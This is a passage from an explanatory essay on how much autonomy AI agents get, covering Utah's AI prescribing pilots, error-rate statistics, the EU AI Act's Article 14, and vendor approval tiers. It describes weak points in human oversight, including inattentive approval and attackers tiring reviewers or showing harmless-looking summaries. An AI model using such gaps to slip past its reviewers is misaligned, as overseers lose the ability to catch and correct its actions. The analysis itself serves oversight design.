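In stage 2, the physician can no longer stop a prescription before the patient gets it. The physician can still spot a mistake within about a day, which is probably soon enough for most problems with an acne cream. In stage 3, physicians may never see many of the mistakes. If physicians check one case in ten and recognise every mistake they see, the AI will have made ten mistakes, on average, by the time they find the first.

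Nolla limits what can go wrong by restricting what the AI can treat and prescribe. The system chooses from approved treatments for mild to moderate acne, and it can't prescribe oral medicines. Patients also check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. These check-ins may reveal mistakes the reviewing physicians missed.

The published descriptions of Nolla's stages give numbers of patients but no maximum error rate. Another Utah pilot, Legion Health's programme for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, does have pass marks. Clinicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and in 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

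A pass mark makes it possible to fail, but 250 cases are too few to distinguish reliably between similar systems. Legion's AI passes if it has at most four disagreements. If its long-run agreement rate were 97%, it would still have about a one in eight chance of passing.

### What does a clean record show?

Suppose physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional errors can get through 100 cases without one. If each case has the same independent chance *p* of an error, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is

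(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. For 100 cases, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, and for 500 cases it is about 0.6%. Statisticians call the approximation 3/*n* for this bound the rule of three.

A clean record in 100 cases is compatible with as many as 300 errors in the next 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. Three unnecessary changes of acne cream per 100 patients might be tolerable, but three severe reactions would not be. To show that severe errors happen in fewer than one case in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases without one.

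The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes 1/*r* times as high.

| Cases with no error found | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The last column uses the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. Physicians reviewing 100 acne prescriptions should do much better, because they understand the decisions and checking them is their job. But the table shows why a long run of approvals from an inattentive user is poor evidence, since the record looks cleaner when people miss more mistakes.

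A spotless record is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2%. Somebody therefore has to decide which disagreements reveal a harmful mistake and which are differences of opinion between competent doctors. In early data from Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office. A system isn't necessarily bad because doctors sometimes disagree with it, but high agreement can hide mistakes that the AI and doctors share.

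Cases may not be independent either. If the AI misreads photographs from one model of phone, it may make the same mistake for every patient who has that phone. If 100 reviewed patients used only five models of phone, their results would be little evidence of how well the AI reads photographs from other models.

### When the record no longer applies

The upper bound on the error rate applies only to the system that produced the record and the kinds of cases in it. A model update can fix old errors and introduce new ones, so 500 clean cases from the old version don't establish an upper bound of 0.6% for the new one. The old record still has some value if the two versions behave alike, but the calculation doesn't measure how similar they are.

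A company can recover some of this evidence by running the new version on the old cases. If it gives the same prescription in 590 of 600 cases, physicians need to review only the ten that changed. This works less well for an agent that books flights, because prices and websites have changed since the original task. Rerunning old cases also can't reveal errors in situations those cases didn't include.

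Users may not reset their trust after an update. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew steadily across several model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45, perhaps partly because experienced users carried their trust from one version to the next. That may have worked well if each version was better than the last, but a standing permission would remain in place even if an update made the agent worse at the permitted task.

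A track record is weaker evidence for new kinds of cases, even when the model stays the same. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the programme to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. A clean record with adult acne would be little evidence of how the system would perform in any of these cases. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that Doctronic's pilot deals with this by requiring 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug. A travel assistant could similarly keep separate records for domestic trips and for trips that need a visa.

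Unusual cases can also be missing from a record that seems to cover them. If one acne patient in 100 has a condition that the AI mistakes for ordinary acne, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. Reviewers could deliberately include such cases in a test before the launch.

A system's track record is an even poorer guide to its future safety when attackers are involved, because they look for the cases it handles badly. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Yet outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but a practitioner still had to authorise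 every prescription renewal.

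## Who sets the level, and what do laws and developers' rules require?

In Utah, a state office decides how much a prescribing AI may do alone. Most assistants have no such regulator. The developer, the organisation that deploys the assistant and the user set its autonomy level.

### Defaults, locks and personal choices

The developer builds the controls and picks the default. An organisation can then lock some settings for its staff, and the user chooses among the rest. Suppose the stranded traveller is on a business trip. The developer has made the assistant ask before it enters a card number. The employer has locked a rule that a manager must approve any fare above €500. The traveller has told the assistant to ask before booking anything that leaves before seven. Nobody planned how these rules would combine, but booking a €540 seat on the 6:10 now triggers two questions to the traveller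 and one to the manager.

Dividing the choice of autonomy level makes sense because each party knows something the others don't. The developer knows where the model tends to fail, the employer knows how much a mistake would harm the company, and the traveller knows they have a meeting at ten. But people can end up with settings they didn't choose and can't change, as happened to a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose agent another team had set up.

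Defaults probably matter most, because many people never change them. When Anthropic dropped manual approval as Claude Code's default in August 2026, it raised the autonomy level of new sessions for everyone who had never chosen a setting.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates part of the choice of autonomy level for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires providers (the developers) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but the article sets no maximum autonomy level. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out.

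The table applies the article's list to an agent that screens job applications.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With the screening agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misreads scanned CVs, and notice if it rejects everyone from one college |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Remember that a name at the top of a list looks better than it should |
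| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means a strong applicant or just many matching keywords |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite someone the agent rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt a batch of rejection emails and see which ones have gone out |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some discretion. The rule is much stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. The real figure is probably higher, because both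 people see the same blurry image and know that the system reported a match.

According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a separate article of the Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Which assistants does it cover, and from when?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the general rules for AI systems apply to them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Article 14 therefore covers an agent only if it is high-risk. An agent can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify because its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment.

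*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. Recruitment agents are high-risk. Customer-service agents generally aren't, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions, and coding agents mainly face other rules. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only rebooks flights, or most of the agents in the experiments on permission prompts and plans.

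General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), their classification depends on how the provider presents the product as a whole. If the provider markets an assistant for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the assistant counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An assistant sold for "any office task" could therefore count as high-risk, because office tasks include screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

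The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A provider therefore can't avoid that classification by adding a person.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent that gets one every few months could quickly lose this exemption.

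Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published. The standard on human oversight was unfinished, so providers had no official test of whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

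### Would a permission prompt be enough?

An approval prompt alone would probably not satisfy Article 14. Suppose the screening agent asks a recruiter to approve each rejection email. The recruiter can disregard the agent's judgement, as the article requires. But the prompt lets the recruiter stop the agent only when it asks for approval, and provides no way to reverse a rejection already sent. It also shows one applicant at a time, so the recruiter could approve 40 reasonable-looking rejections without noticing that all 40 applicants went to the same college.

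The law is less clear if the provider adds a stop button and a good overview but the recruiter still approves everything unread. The article requires that overseers be "enabled" to do their job, so a provider could argue that its duty ends once the tools work. The opposing argument is that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose design reliably leads people to approve carelessly. On that reading, a result like Anthropic's, in which testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands, would count against a provider. The second reading better fits the article's purpose of preventing harm, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

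The duty concerning over-reliance may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause over-reliance. Knowing about the risks also didn't seem to make the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey check more closely.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, argues that providers and deployers of agents need evidence of oversight for every action, because steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. That is a good reason to log every action, but not to have a person approve each one, since someone who judges each step separately may approve the whole series.

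### The tiers OpenAI and Amazon chose

Developers have also written their own rules. OpenAI set three tiers for Operator, its web-browsing agent, and Amazon offers two in Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to build agents.

| Product | Tier | On the cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user confirms actions with real-world consequences | The traveller approves the payment |
| Operator | The user must actively watch on sensitive sites, such as email | The traveller watches it search their inbox for the booking reference |
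| Operator | The agent refuses high-risk tasks | It won't move savings to cover the fare |
| Bedrock Agents | The user confirms a proposed action | The traveller says yes to the 6:10 |
| Bedrock Agents | The user takes back control and can change the details before the action runs | The traveller switches to the 7:30 and adds a checked bag |

Operator's middle tier puts the user in much the same position as the driver of a partly automated car. Supervision might work better here than in a car, because a visit to an inbox can be over in a minute or two. Refusal is the only tier that doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it also denies the user the benefit of the task.

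Amazon's second tier gives the person more to do than say yes or no. This fits evidence from simulators that people recover better when they have kept doing part of the work, although nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for this product. Every tier except watching also depends on a person or software recognising beforehand which actions are consequential.

None of these tiers requires approval of every click, and the industry has become openly sceptical of it. In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to tire reviewers out on purpose or show them harmless-looking summaries.

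The Singapore government's model framework similarly calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, which include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and limits the user has set. The list is sensible, but it leaves open who decides that an action is irreversible and what happens when the agent gets it wrong.

### Ban, certify or test?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. On this view, developers should not give agents the highest level of autonomy, however capable they become.

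Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that a person who intervened would make it worse. The first exception is persuasive if the environment really is closed. The second is weaker, because even if people shouldn't edit the work, they could keep the power to pause the agent or reject the result.

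A ban would also be easy to evade. A developer could add a single approval step, which would make the user an approver instead of an observer. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that earns money by itself is about as risky as one that can do the same after one simple approval.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, instead base the limit on the task's risk. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk routine work, require human supervision at moderate risk, and reserve high-risk decisions for people. This avoids banning harmless automation, but it still assumes that a person who formally makes a decision has really considered it.

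Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent never exceeds the stated level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could then see how an agent behaves before connecting it to their own agents.

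Certification is difficult in practice because users and organisations change the level after the sale. Anyone who can run Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed has an agent close to the observer level, so an accurate certificate would have to list that level whatever the default was. Developers might respond by selling versions with locked settings, which would make the certificates more useful. A new model or tool would also invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor changes, but small changes can have large effects on when an agent consults the user. Certificates also limit only autonomy, so an agent certified for the approver level could still cause harm if its users approve everything.

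Anthropic argues that rules should not prescribe how people and agents interact. In its February 2026 recommendation, as quoted by the third-party site jc-aiwiki, the company warns that requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should ask instead whether people are in a position to intervene effectively. The experiments on permission prompts mostly support the warning, although Anthropic has a commercial interest here too.

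The best reply is that an inspector can easily check whether an agent asks for approval, but not whether people could intervene effectively. Without a test for that, each company would judge its own product. Article 14 has the same weakness because it mostly describes what overseers must be able to do, and the standard that might make this measurable isn't finished.

A regulator could test an arrangement as Anthropic did in its trial, by planting dangerous actions in ordinary work. If the arrangement stopped all of 30 independent planted actions, the regulator could be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of actions like them. The planted actions would have to be rare, or the people in the test would start looking for them.

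The regulator would also have to decide whose interventions count. In Anthropic's trial, the automated review stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, so it would come close to passing even with nobody watching. That could be enough if the rule is meant only to prevent harm, but if it is meant to keep people in control, the regulator would also have to test whether they knew what the agent had done and could still change it.
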